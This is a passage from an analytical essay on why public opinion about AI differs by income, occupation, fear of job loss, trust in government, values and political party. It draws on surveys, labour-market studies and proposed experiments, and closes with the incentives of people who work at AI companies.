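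One likely reason is that people with higher incomes use AI more. In the March poll, 11% of workers in households with incomes under $50,000 used AI to help with their job, compared with 27% in households with $50,000–100,000, 41% in those with $100,000–200,000, and 62% in those above $200,000. No attitude in the poll varies as much with income as this use does. Many well-paid people can save an afternoon's work by using AI, while many low-paid people mainly hear about it or know it as something a manager uses.

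White-collar workers are 31 points more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% and 18%), and 11 points more likely to expect more good than harm from AI in their daily lives. If the difference in use explained the entire difference in expectations, every 10-point rise in use would raise favourable answers by about 3.5 points. By this rough calculation, the 51-point gap in use between the richest and poorest households would account for about 18 points of the 26-point gap in their favourable answers.

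That estimate is probably too high. White-collar workers are also better paid and better educated, so the calculation attributes some of the effects of income and schooling to AI use. Liking AI may also lead people to use it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that six in ten people who don't use chatbots give lack of interest as a major reason, while less than a third say the same about not knowing how. An experiment that gave low-income workers free access to AI and training could show whether using it changes their views.

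Familiarity with AI by itself explains much less. In the March poll, 61% of the richest group and 42% of the poorest said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. People who say this are only modestly more favourable to AI than those who know little, so the difference in claimed knowledge alone would make the richest group only about 3 points more favourable than the poorest. People who claim to know a great deal are also the most likely to be very concerned (50%, compared with 31% of those who know hardly anything). Education cannot explain most of the 26-point income gap either. Graduates are 9 points more likely than other adults to expect more good than harm, so even if everyone in the richest group had a degree and nobody in the poorest did, education would account for no more than about 9 points of the gap.

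Savings are another possible reason, because they cushion the loss of a job. Two people with different savings could make the same forecast about AI and the economy but expect very different consequences for themselves. The poll fits this idea fairly well. Majorities at every income level expect fewer jobs, including 63% of the richest group and 72% of the poorest, yet the richest are twice as likely as the poorest to think AI will do more good than harm in their own lives.

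Rich people might also give the same answers because they own shares in AI companies or because AI makes their work easier. Household income is also a poor measure of financial security. A retired couple may have a small income and large savings, while a young lawyer with student debt may have a large income and little saved. Separating these explanations would require a survey that asks the same people about their savings, their investments and how they use AI. Trials that give a guaranteed income to poor households chosen by lottery could test the effect of financial security more directly if researchers also asked recipients and non-recipients about AI.

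Feeling represented by the people in charge of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference in views between rich and poor Americans. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI development is being led by people or organisations that represent their interests, only 8% of the richest group and 5% of the poorest said yes. The richest were also slightly more likely to say no (48%, compared with 45% of the poorest).

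The answers about health care are the best clue that people are thinking about their own share of the benefits. The gap between the richest and poorest is 32 points for health care and 8 for education, whereas a general liking for technology among the rich should produce similar gaps on every subject. If the argument about scarce services were right, poor Americans would be more favorable than rich ones on health care, since they have the most trouble getting medical care and should gain the most from a cheap substitute.

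Poorer people may expect AI to be worse than a doctor, or expect to get it in place of a doctor while richer patients get both. When the pollsters described an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 20% of the poorest group still wanted to rely on a human alone, compared with 8% of the richest. Most people at every income level wanted a human and the AI together, which patients with good insurance have more reason to expect.

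## Occupation and the threat to jobs

Income is only a rough guide to what AI might do to someone's livelihood. A program that writes well threatens someone who writes reports but not someone who repairs lifts, even if both earn the same salary. Economists therefore estimate each job's occupational exposure, meaning how much AI could affect it, by examining the tasks it involves.

### Scoring a job task by task

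In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) devised a scale that many later studies use. For each task listed in standard American descriptions of occupations, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this by itself, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 if it could not do so even with that software. An occupation's core tasks count twice as much as its supplementary ones.

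Here is a simplified version of a paralegal's job, with illustrative scores:

| Task | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters and contracts | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarise long documents | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Search the firm's files for similar cases | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interview clients and witnesses | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver papers to the court | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 5 out of a possible 9, so the paralegal's exposure is 0.56. A roofer with three physical core tasks and one supplementary task, writing estimates, would score 1 out of 7, or 0.14.

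Earlier machines and software mostly took over work that followed fixed rules, such as welding the same joint or sorting standard forms. Language models can handle text that differs from one case to the next, which lawyers and managers spend much of their day reading and writing. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, compared 708 American occupations and found a strong positive correlation between exposure to language models and pay. Eloundou and colleagues found the same trend, with many exceptions in both directions.

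The pattern is similar across countries. For *Generative AI and jobs*, an index from the International Labour Organization, 1,640 workers rated how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, and experts then reviewed the ratings. *Generative AI and Jobs*, Aix-Marseille University's summary of the index, puts the share of exposed jobs at 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones.

The scores measure how much of a job AI could speed up, not how many people will lose that job. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) try to come closer to measuring displacement. Their measure combines what language models could do in theory with records of what people use them for, and gives extra weight to automated uses.

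If the threat to jobs drives caution about AI, professionals should now be warier than manual workers, who had more reason to worry about earlier waves of automation.

### Who fears for their job

A British survey found the opposite of this prediction. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes a March 2025 YouGov poll of 1,061 people. Only 24% of professionals and managers saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 35% of manual workers and 39% of people in administrative, sales and service jobs. Professionals were also the most likely to see it as an opportunity (41%). Having a degree made no apparent difference.

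American surveys from 2026 fit the prediction better. In a May poll by SurveyMonkey (2026) for the broadcaster CNBC, 37% of workers in the technology industry said AI made their job feel less secure, compared with 25% in finance and business services and 9% in construction and skilled trades. Graduates were more likely to say this than workers without a degree (25% and 16%).

The two polls used different questions in different countries, and AI improved a great deal in the 14 months between them. Professionals may have become more worried over that time. Quartz (2026) reports that in a monthly survey of about 1,300 households by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the fear that unemployment will rise has recently grown most among educated people on high incomes. For most of the survey's history, poorer and less educated people were more pessimistic. But the survey covers unemployment from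 any cause, and richer Americans also worried more than poorer ones at the start of the 2008 recession, which AI did not cause.

A larger American study, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), measures the link with exposure directly. It surveyed about 25,000 workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones, a small difference in the predicted direction.

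Other polls suggest that exposure has a limited influence on fear. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans said AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and Konduparty reports that this worry was broadly similar across education levels. Many people may not know that office work is the most exposed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the study of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians mentioned earlier, found that people were slightly less pessimistic about AI's effect on high-skilled jobs than on low-skilled ones.

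Occupation may also explain some of the divisions between political parties. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI. They also use AI more than Republicans, but this difference disappears once education, industry and occupation are held constant. The same factors could explain part of the difference in fear.

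Using AI at work seems to make some people more afraid and others less. In the Exeter poll, 18% of frequent users saw AI as a threat to their job, compared with 49% of non-users. Hartley and colleagues found the reverse in the United States, where people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for everyone else. Among regular AI users in SurveyMonkey's survey, 24% felt less secure because of AI and 27% felt more secure.

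What people use AI for may affect how much they fear it. In Hartley and colleagues' study, 49% of the less fearful users had AI help them write, compared with 34% of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. The researchers suggest that people who watch AI do the central part of their job conclude that it could replace them, while people who use it to polish their drafts see it as an aid. Among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation, fear also rises by about 3 percentage points for every ten extra hours of use a week. This doesn't prove that use causes the fear, because an employer planning to cut staff might also press workers to use AI more.

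*Automation from the Worker’s Perspective* (2024), based on a survey that Amazon sponsored, found that workers who felt valued by their employer were more likely to think new technology would benefit them. In an experiment, the prospect of financial incentives improved people's view of automation, but the prospect of more say over how their employer used it did not. This supports the idea that people judge a technology partly by their share of the gains.

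### How far the threat has materialised

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by mid-2026. Hartley and colleagues name seven large companies, including Amazon and Verizon, that have cited AI as a reason for big layoffs since 2025. But The Star reported in June 2026 that many of the announced cuts were at technology companies, while the overall economy had been adding jobs strongly. Employers added 172,000 jobs in May and unemployment held steady, according to Konduparty.

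Young graduates have had a harder time. Quartz reports that unemployment among recent graduates was about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and that 41.5% of those with work held jobs that didn't require their degree. AI may be only part of the reason, because companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and have been cutting back since.

Announced layoffs can overstate or understate the effect of AI. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a job that a company never advertises because AI can do the work doesn't show up as a layoff. Hartley and colleagues instead compared how job advertisements and job losses changed after the release of ChatGPT in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no statistically significant effect on advertisements up to February 2025 or on job losses up to November 2025.

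Their estimates still don't rule out real harm. Where predicted AI use was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.37 points. The usual rate is about 1.1%, so the top of that range would mean a third more workers becoming unemployed each month. When the researchers used Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of exposure instead, they found a statistically significant 11% drop in job advertisements. They distrust this result because companies that were already cutting costs may have been the quickest to adopt AI. They also cite other studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers.

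Workers therefore fear far more job losses than researchers can detect. If their average estimate of 20% is right, one American worker in five will lose their job to AI within two years. Nothing on that scale had begun by mid-2026. But researchers first asked all workers, not just AI users, in March 2026, so the forecast runs until 2028 and the lack of mass layoffs so far can't prove it wrong. The fear matters to a study of opinion because people can act on it before anything has happened to them.

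### Fear for others and fear for oneself

Far more people worry about AI's effect on the economy than about its effect on their own job. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports a YouGov poll for Udemy, a company that sells online training, in which 70% of British respondents were concerned about AI's impact on the economy and 39% about its effect on their own occupation. The American figures were 72% and 47%. Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, which analyses Pew data, found an even larger gap, with nearly three in four workers concerned about workers in general and one in three about themselves.

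The British figures imply that at least 31% of respondents had purely sociotropic concerns, meaning that they worried about the economy but not about their own occupation. Fear of losing their own jobs can't explain these respondents' concern, nor can it easily explain the views of retired people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

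Udemy's *Inside the AI Blind Spot* (2025) treats the gap as a sign that workers are deceiving themselves about their own prospects. Some may be, but Udemy has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need training, and the two answers are consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone would have reason to worry about the economy, while nine workers in ten would be right to think their own job was safe.

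Sociotropic concern can also be self-interested. Mass unemployment would lower wages and tax revenue, and would also hurt people who kept their jobs. In a King's College London survey reported by Euronews (2026), seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, and one in five thought widespread unemployment could lead to civil unrest. A comfortable retired person might fear unrest for entirely selfish reasons. So the gap between personal and sociotropic worry counts only against a narrow version of self-interest, in which people care just about their own jobs.

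Experiments can show which kind of worry changes people's politics. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), the British experiment described earlier, asked people with ChatGPT accounts to improve a work email, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

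Using ChatGPT did not, on average, change people's fear for their own jobs. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to want the government to limit AI or to see it as a serious threat to humanity. But they also supported government help with training more, which the researchers attribute to concern for others.

The results for particular groups fit self-interest better than the averages do, because in each group support for the welfare state moved in the same direction as people's fear for their own jobs. Among people without a degree, using ChatGPT raised the share who expected to lose their job to someone better with technology from 6% to 14%, and their support for social policy rose more than graduates' did. Among women, the share with this fear fell from 13% to 7%, and support for unemployment benefits also fell. Men became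 slightly more fearful and more supportive of benefits. These groups are small and some of the differences could be chance, so the results make the researchers' interpretation less secure but don't overturn it. The draft's published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), makes the narrower claim that exposure to AI strengthens support for policies that help people adapt, such as retraining.

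Battiston and colleagues tested the effect of political arguments rather than direct experience. In autumn 2024 they showed some respondents an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The politician promised new jobs and growth in one version, warned of lost jobs and worse conditions in another, and presented both possibilities in a third. Among respondents who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

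None of the statements made people think they were more likely to lose their own job, so the researchers conclude that the extra demand for intervention was sociotropic, meaning that it came from concern for society as a whole. But the statements were about the whole economy and gave people little new information about their own occupations, so the experiment couldn't show how people would react to a specific threat to their own work. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed some of the respondents again about two months later.

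In the same study, about 43% of all respondents said they would sign an online petition about AI and automation, but only around 3% of the sample did. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention the most, but it didn't make people any more willing to sign.

### What job fear makes people want

Most research on earlier automation found that threatened workers prefer compensation, such as unemployment benefits or redistribution, to retraining. The results of experiments on AI and other new technology are more mixed.

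People who see a technology as a threat to their own work may want to restrict it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a Spanish study with a similar result, in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those who lose from it.

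Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* found a different result in the United States. Telling workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation affected the levels of tax and government payments they wanted. The results may differ because a percentage makes people think about losing their income, and so about insurance, while a video of a machine doing their work makes them think about stopping the machine. Workers who feared automation more were also more likely to intend to retrain or join a union.

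Information about AI has little effect on many people. In Heinrich and Witko's experiment, news about technology's effect on routine or white-collar work changed support for regulation only modestly on average. People who knew more about technology reacted strongly to the news about AI, especially when it concerned their own kind of work. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Menon and Zhang told Americans that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. Participants expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. People may need to know enough about the technology to work out what a forecast means for them.

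Beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI also predict which policies people prefer. Dolan (2026) reports on a survey of about 6,000 adults that sorted them into four groups by their expectations (*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation of businesses or bans on certain systems. Optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining and financial assistance.

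The original paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's likely effects on workers, consumers and prices. *Public Opinion Quarterly* later accepted it under a slightly different title. An account from Caltech dates the survey to November 2023, so the 2026 headline about a "looming" battle was based on opinions that were already more than two and a half years old. The survey measured whom people expected AI to harm, which is different from whom they would blame. The researchers' warning that politicians could exploit these beliefs is a reasonable inference, but Battiston and colleagues found that political statements about AI brought people closer to the middle.

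Policies that protect jobs don't necessarily make AI safer. A rule that a human lawyer must approve every contract would help paralegals but wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model. Retraining and unemployment benefits could reduce resistance to rapid development by making it less painful. A slower pace would serve both aims, at least if it applied to the development of more powerful models as well as to their use at work.

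Job threat is also a poor predictor of general support for regulation. In the seven-country study described earlier, occupation made almost no difference to that support. A clear threat to a particular job may still make people want particular rules, as the video experiment suggests.

### Job fear and catastrophic risk

None of these experiments tests whether fear for one's job makes people more worried about an AI catastrophe. The closest is the British experiment with ChatGPT, which measured agreement that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. Agreement fell among people who had used ChatGPT, but their average fear of losing their jobs did not, so the two worries can change separately. However, the experiment changed people's experience of AI, not the threat to their work, and the ChatGPT of July 2023 was much less capable than current systems.

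A programmer who watches AI do a week's work in an hour may conclude that it is more capable than she thought, and become more worried about both her job and human control. But mediocre AI can also destroy jobs if it is cheap enough, and a call-centre worker who loses his job to a bad chatbot has no reason to think it could take over the world. To test whether the threat to jobs affects views on AI safety, researchers could show workers videos of AI doing their main task, then ask them about catastrophe and safety tests as well as taxes and benefits.

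Many people worry about both job losses and control of AI, whether or not one concern causes the other. Fortune's *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults consider both that important. One interviewee, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where the technology was going.

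## Trust, values and party as rival explanations

Income, occupation and fear of losing a job don't explain most of the differences in opinion about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found in American data from October 2025 that personal characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than negligible effects, and both were modest.

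The best argument against the material claim is that people know too little about their own stake in AI to base their opinions on it. A bookkeeper may not know whether she will lose her job to AI or earn more because of it. But she knows whether she trusts the government, what she thinks is right and which party she votes for, so she answers a pollster's question about AI on that basis. If rich and poor people differ in trust and values, income will predict opinion even if nobody thinks about money when answering.

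### Trust in governments and regulators

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that trust in an institution can substitute for confidence in its AI. For example, a patient may accept an AI's diagnosis because she trusts the hospital.

Trust could therefore explain the gap between rich and poor countries. This explanation would fit the Melbourne finding that people in emerging economies are more often satisfied with existing AI laws. Suppose that in every country, 60% of people who trust their government to regulate AI view AI favourably, compared with 30% of people who don't, whatever their income. If 70% of people in a poor country have this trust and 40% in a rich one, then 51% of people in the poor country will view AI favourably and 42% in the rich one. In this example, GDP is linked to opinion only because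 it is linked to trust.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey in its member countries, most of them rich. The survey asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs, fair treatment and human control over critical decisions. On average, 35% of people were confident of none of the six, and 22% were confident of five or six. Within countries, people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic, but countries with higher trust were not necessarily more optimistic overall. Norway, for example, is known for trust in its institutions but was among the most sceptical countries.

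So general trust explains differences between individuals better than it explains differences between countries, at least in the OECD. China and India, where people are especially favourable to AI, are not members, so the survey can't show whether trust explains the worldwide divide.

Confidence in regulation looks like a better explanation of country differences. According to the OECD, few people in Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Slovenia and the Slovak Republic expect their government to regulate new technologies appropriately, and all of these countries except Slovenia are also among the most sceptical about government use of AI. In Switzerland and South Korea, confidence in regulation and in government use of AI are both well above average. Income can't explain why 30% of people in Ireland and 60% in Switzerland expect good regulation, because both countries are rich.

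Among individuals, expecting the government to regulate AI appropriately was the strongest predictor of optimism in the OECD's analysis. People who expected this were confident of 0.75 more outcomes, out of six, on average than otherwise similar people. The difference between men and women was 0.21, with men more confident. But the comparison overstates how much trust explains, because expecting the government to regulate AI well is very close to expecting it to use AI well, and someone who thinks highly of the government will say yes to both.

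Trust may also depend on material circumstances. People with money worries trust their governments less, and they were 9 percentage points less likely to be very positive about government use of AI. The OECD's analysis adjusts for education and demographics, but financial worry isn't among the controls it lists, so some of the apparent effect of trust may come from financial insecurity. A poor person who has found the state unhelpful has reason to expect little from its AI, and that expectation is partly a judgement about how much she herself will gain.

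The evidence that trust explains support for regulating AI is weak. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study, found no significant association between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. Trust in government may have two effects that cancel out, because people who trust the government may expect its rules to work but may also think it is already handling AI well enough.

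Trust may matter more for people's views on who should regulate AI. In that study, people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to technology firms as regulators. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. The researchers suggest that people look to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

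### Values and what people can afford

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who feel economically secure can give more attention to goals other than money, such as self-expression or protecting nature. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, describe a line of research, begun by Inglehart, in which people repeatedly report caring more about values relative to material concerns as they get richer. Inglehart also thought that people form these priorities largely while growing up. If so, someone who had a comfortable childhood but is now poor should still hold post-material values, whatever they stand to gain or lose from AI.

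Enke and colleagues build a model of voting on a similar idea. All voters care about both their values and their finances, but the weight on values rises with income. In a simplified version, a voter prefers party B to party A if

w × V > (1 − w) × E

where V is how much better B suits the voter's values, E is how much better A suits their finances, and w is the weight on values.

To measure these weights, the researchers asked 1,198 Americans to divide 100 points among ten issues according to how much each would affect their choice of candidate. Five were social issues, such as immigration and abortion, and five were economic, such as taxes and health care. The estimated weight on each social issue rose from about 8.4 points in households with incomes below $10,000 a year to 9.5 in those with at least $150,000, or from about 42 points to 47.5 for all five together.

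Suppose two voters, one from each of these income groups, expect neither to gain nor to lose from AI, and both think it is wrong for companies to gamble with other people's lives. Party B's plan to regulate AI is worth 8 to each of them, and party A's tax policy is worth 6. For the poorer voter, w is 0.42, so A scores 3.48 against 3.36 for B, and that voter chooses A. For the richer voter, w is 0.475, which raises B's score to 3.80 and lowers A's to 3.15, so that voter chooses B.

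Income has changed a vote about AI even though neither voter had any self-interest in AI. This differs from the explanation that safety is a luxury good, because the voters aren't protecting their own lives.

The effect is small, though. With these weights, income changes the vote only if V is between about 1.1 and 1.4 times E. The model predicts that values will influence rich people's votes more than poor people's, whether those values favor or oppose slowing AI. This doesn't imply that richer people will be warier of AI. Someone who believes that slowing AI is wrong because it denies sick people a cure would also give that belief more weight as they got richer.

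Values could also help explain why the pattern between countries differs from the pattern within them. Enke and colleagues discuss a similar reversal in American elections, where richer people are more likely to vote Republican but richer states are more likely to vote Democratic. In their model, extra income gives moral conservatives both economic and moral reasons to vote Republican, while it gives moral liberals economic reasons to vote Republican and moral reasons to vote Democratic. Income therefore affects votes more in conservative Kentucky than in liberal Connecticut, and if conservative states are also poorer, the relationship between income and voting can reverse across states. Opinion on AI might work the same way if people in poorer countries value technological progress more, but a general score for "optimism about AI" can't show this because it mixes values with expected gains.

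The direct evidence on AI is mixed. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found that 45% of college graduates were highly concerned about those impacts, compared with 25% of people without a high-school degree. This fits Inglehart's thesis, although graduates may simply have read more about data centres.

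The post-material values thesis also fits the finding that richer people in the seven-country study support regulation more than poorer people with the same beliefs about risk. It fits badly with the elite's weaker preference for safety over innovation. The researchers link the similarly weak preference in India and China to a desire for growth at an earlier stage of development. The thesis would explain that, but so would self-interest, since people in a growing economy may expect to gain more from innovation.

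### How American parties changed places

Partisan opinion in the United States offers a better test of self-interest, because it has changed much faster than people's incomes or occupations.

In 2023, Republicans were warier of AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 percentage points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Overall concern changed little because the parties moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park put it at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026.

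More recent polls show Democrats as the warier party. The last two rows of this table come from YouGov (2026) and a later YouGov poll:

| | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI development is moving too fast | May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

These are different questions, so the table doesn't show that a 1-point gap grew to 24 points in fifteen months. A Republican who is more concerned than excited might still call the risks "somewhat serious". The gap on the speed of development is also fairly small, and large majorities of both parties think AI development is too fast.

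YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides better evidence of a real divergence between liberals and conservatives, because it tracks one worry over time. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Some of this divide may reflect worry about technology in general, since 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans in another YouGov survey were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race.

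Changes in material position can't plausibly explain a 19-point rise in concern among liberals over three years. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, the share who were very concerned about AI differed by only 9 points between the richest and poorest Americans. Even if income caused that whole gap, moving every liberal from the richest group to the poorest would raise their concern by about 9 points, less than half the actual increase, and liberals' incomes didn't fall anywhere near that much.

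Exposure to AI at work could have contributed to the divergence between Democrats and Republicans, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. AI improved enormously over this period, and Democrats tend to work in more exposed occupations, so their stakes could have risen more even if nobody changed jobs. But in the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI only 5 percentage points higher than other workers did. Even if every Democrat had an exposed job and no Republican did, the two parties' average estimates would differ by only those 5 points.

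The change of president in January 2025 probably explains some of the partisan difference in trust. In a March 2025 survey, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024, when a Democrat was president. Trust in regulators evidently depends partly on whose party is in charge, although Democrats may also be judging what the new administration has done.

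Which party holds the presidency doesn't explain every change in concern about AI. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and the release of ChatGPT is a more obvious reason for that. Some people also change parties, and if voters who like AI became Republicans, average Republican concern would fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly could show whether this happened.

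Party leaders may still have room to shape opinion, since voters don't seem to have decided which party is better on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican advantage on the issue in September 2026. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

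### Support for regulation in Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) compares income, politics and beliefs in a single model, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. The survey took place in June 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect the variables that directly predict one another. Income has no arrow leading to support for legal requirements. It leads to voting intention, which in turn leads to support, so any influence of income passes through politics. The researchers then calculated how much each variable contributes to support:

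| | Contribution to support for legal requirements |
|---|---|
| Opinion of the EU's rules | 32.9% |
| Voting intention | 13.4% |
| Having recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 12.3% |
| Income | 0.6% |
| Age | 0.5% |
| Education | 0.3% |

The ranking counts against the material claim, but the percentages are less impressive than they look. The study defines each one as Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y), the variation in average support between groups divided by the total variation in people's answers. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate, 88% among those who didn't know, and 73% among the 11% who thought them too strict. These figures give about 4.5%, not the published 32.9%. The same formula gives about 2% for voting intention and roughly 0.1% for income. The published percentages therefore seem to be shares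 of the variation the model can predict, which is a small part of the total.

The top predictor, whether people think rules on AI are too strict, explains little, because those who think so will naturally be less keen on having rules. The beliefs behind that opinion are more informative. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Income contributed almost nothing to the fear of losing control.

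Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements among respondents who saw AI at least partly as a risk, but not among those who saw it at least partly as an opportunity. In the first group, worries about jobs were also the main starting point for other worries in the network, so a material fear may still have influenced how people thought about AI's other dangers. However, the arrows in the network are based on answers that people gave at the same time, so they can't establish which worry came first.

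The German result conflicts with the clear income gap in the seven-country study. The German survey asked a yes-or-no question, and when nine people in ten say yes, there is little room for rich and poor to differ. The seven-country study used a seven-point scale, which can separate mild support from strong support. The German survey was also done by telephone, which prevents the careless clicking that may have enlarged the gap in the online seven-country study. But the German survey didn't measure occupation or trust in government, so it can't show whether trust explains people's views better than self-interest does.

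### How to separate the explanations

Adding more variables to a survey won't settle the matter, because trust and values may themselves depend on people's circumstances. Researchers could get around this by changing one thing at a time for people chosen at random, after recording their values, trust and party:

| Random difference | What each explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| Shares in AI companies, or equally valuable shares in other companies | Self-interest: people with AI shares are less willing to restrict AI |
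| A large cash payment, or a small one | Values as a luxury: earlier values predict views on AI better after the large payment |
| Rules enforced by a body the person trusts, or by one they distrust | Trust: support is higher with the trusted body |
| Rules proposed by the person's own party, or by the other party | Party: support is higher for their own party's proposal |

The experiment with AI shares gives people a stake in the technology, while the one with cash makes them richer without tying their income to AI. If cash changed their views on AI safety but shares didn't, income would matter for some reason other than a stake in AI companies.

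The policy would have to involve a large enough trade-off to divide people. Almost everyone supports "regulation", but perhaps half would accept a two-year delay in new AI products for more safety testing. With support near 50%, an experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Groups that large are affordable for comparing regulators and parties, which only requires different wording, but expensive for testing cash payments large enough to make people feel secure.

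The questions would also have to specify the kind of AI. Someone may trust a tax office to use a chatbot and still doubt that any government could control a system more capable than its own experts. Biały and colleagues found almost no studies of attitudes to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

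## The interests of those who build, fund and criticise AI

Most people have an uncertain stake in AI, but the founders, staff and investors of AI companies have a large, visible and immediate one. Self-interest usually influences opinion most under these conditions. These people also decide what to build and, along with campaigners and donors, strongly influence which dangers politicians hear about.

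### From stake to belief

People with a financial stake in AI might view it more favourably than others do even if money has never changed anyone's mind, because people who expect AI to do good are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies than people who expect a disaster. Suppose 500 engineers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and another 500 put it at 20%. If 40% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists join AI companies, the average estimate will be 5.6% inside the companies and 12.8% outside them.

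Pay and shares then give people who joined AI companies a reason not to change their minds. An engineer who keeps most of her savings in her employer's shares would lose money if governments restricted AI. She would also find it painful to admit that she had spent years on something harmful. Her colleagues reinforce her views, because she hears their arguments every day and may lose standing if she disagrees.

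*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, found several motives among them. Many believe that cures for disease and material abundance would justify some harm along the way, and many think that someone will build superintelligence whatever they do. Another motive is financial, as people who expect massive disruption want a stake in the future for themselves and their families. Such a person can hold shares in AI while being pessimistic about its effects on everyone else.

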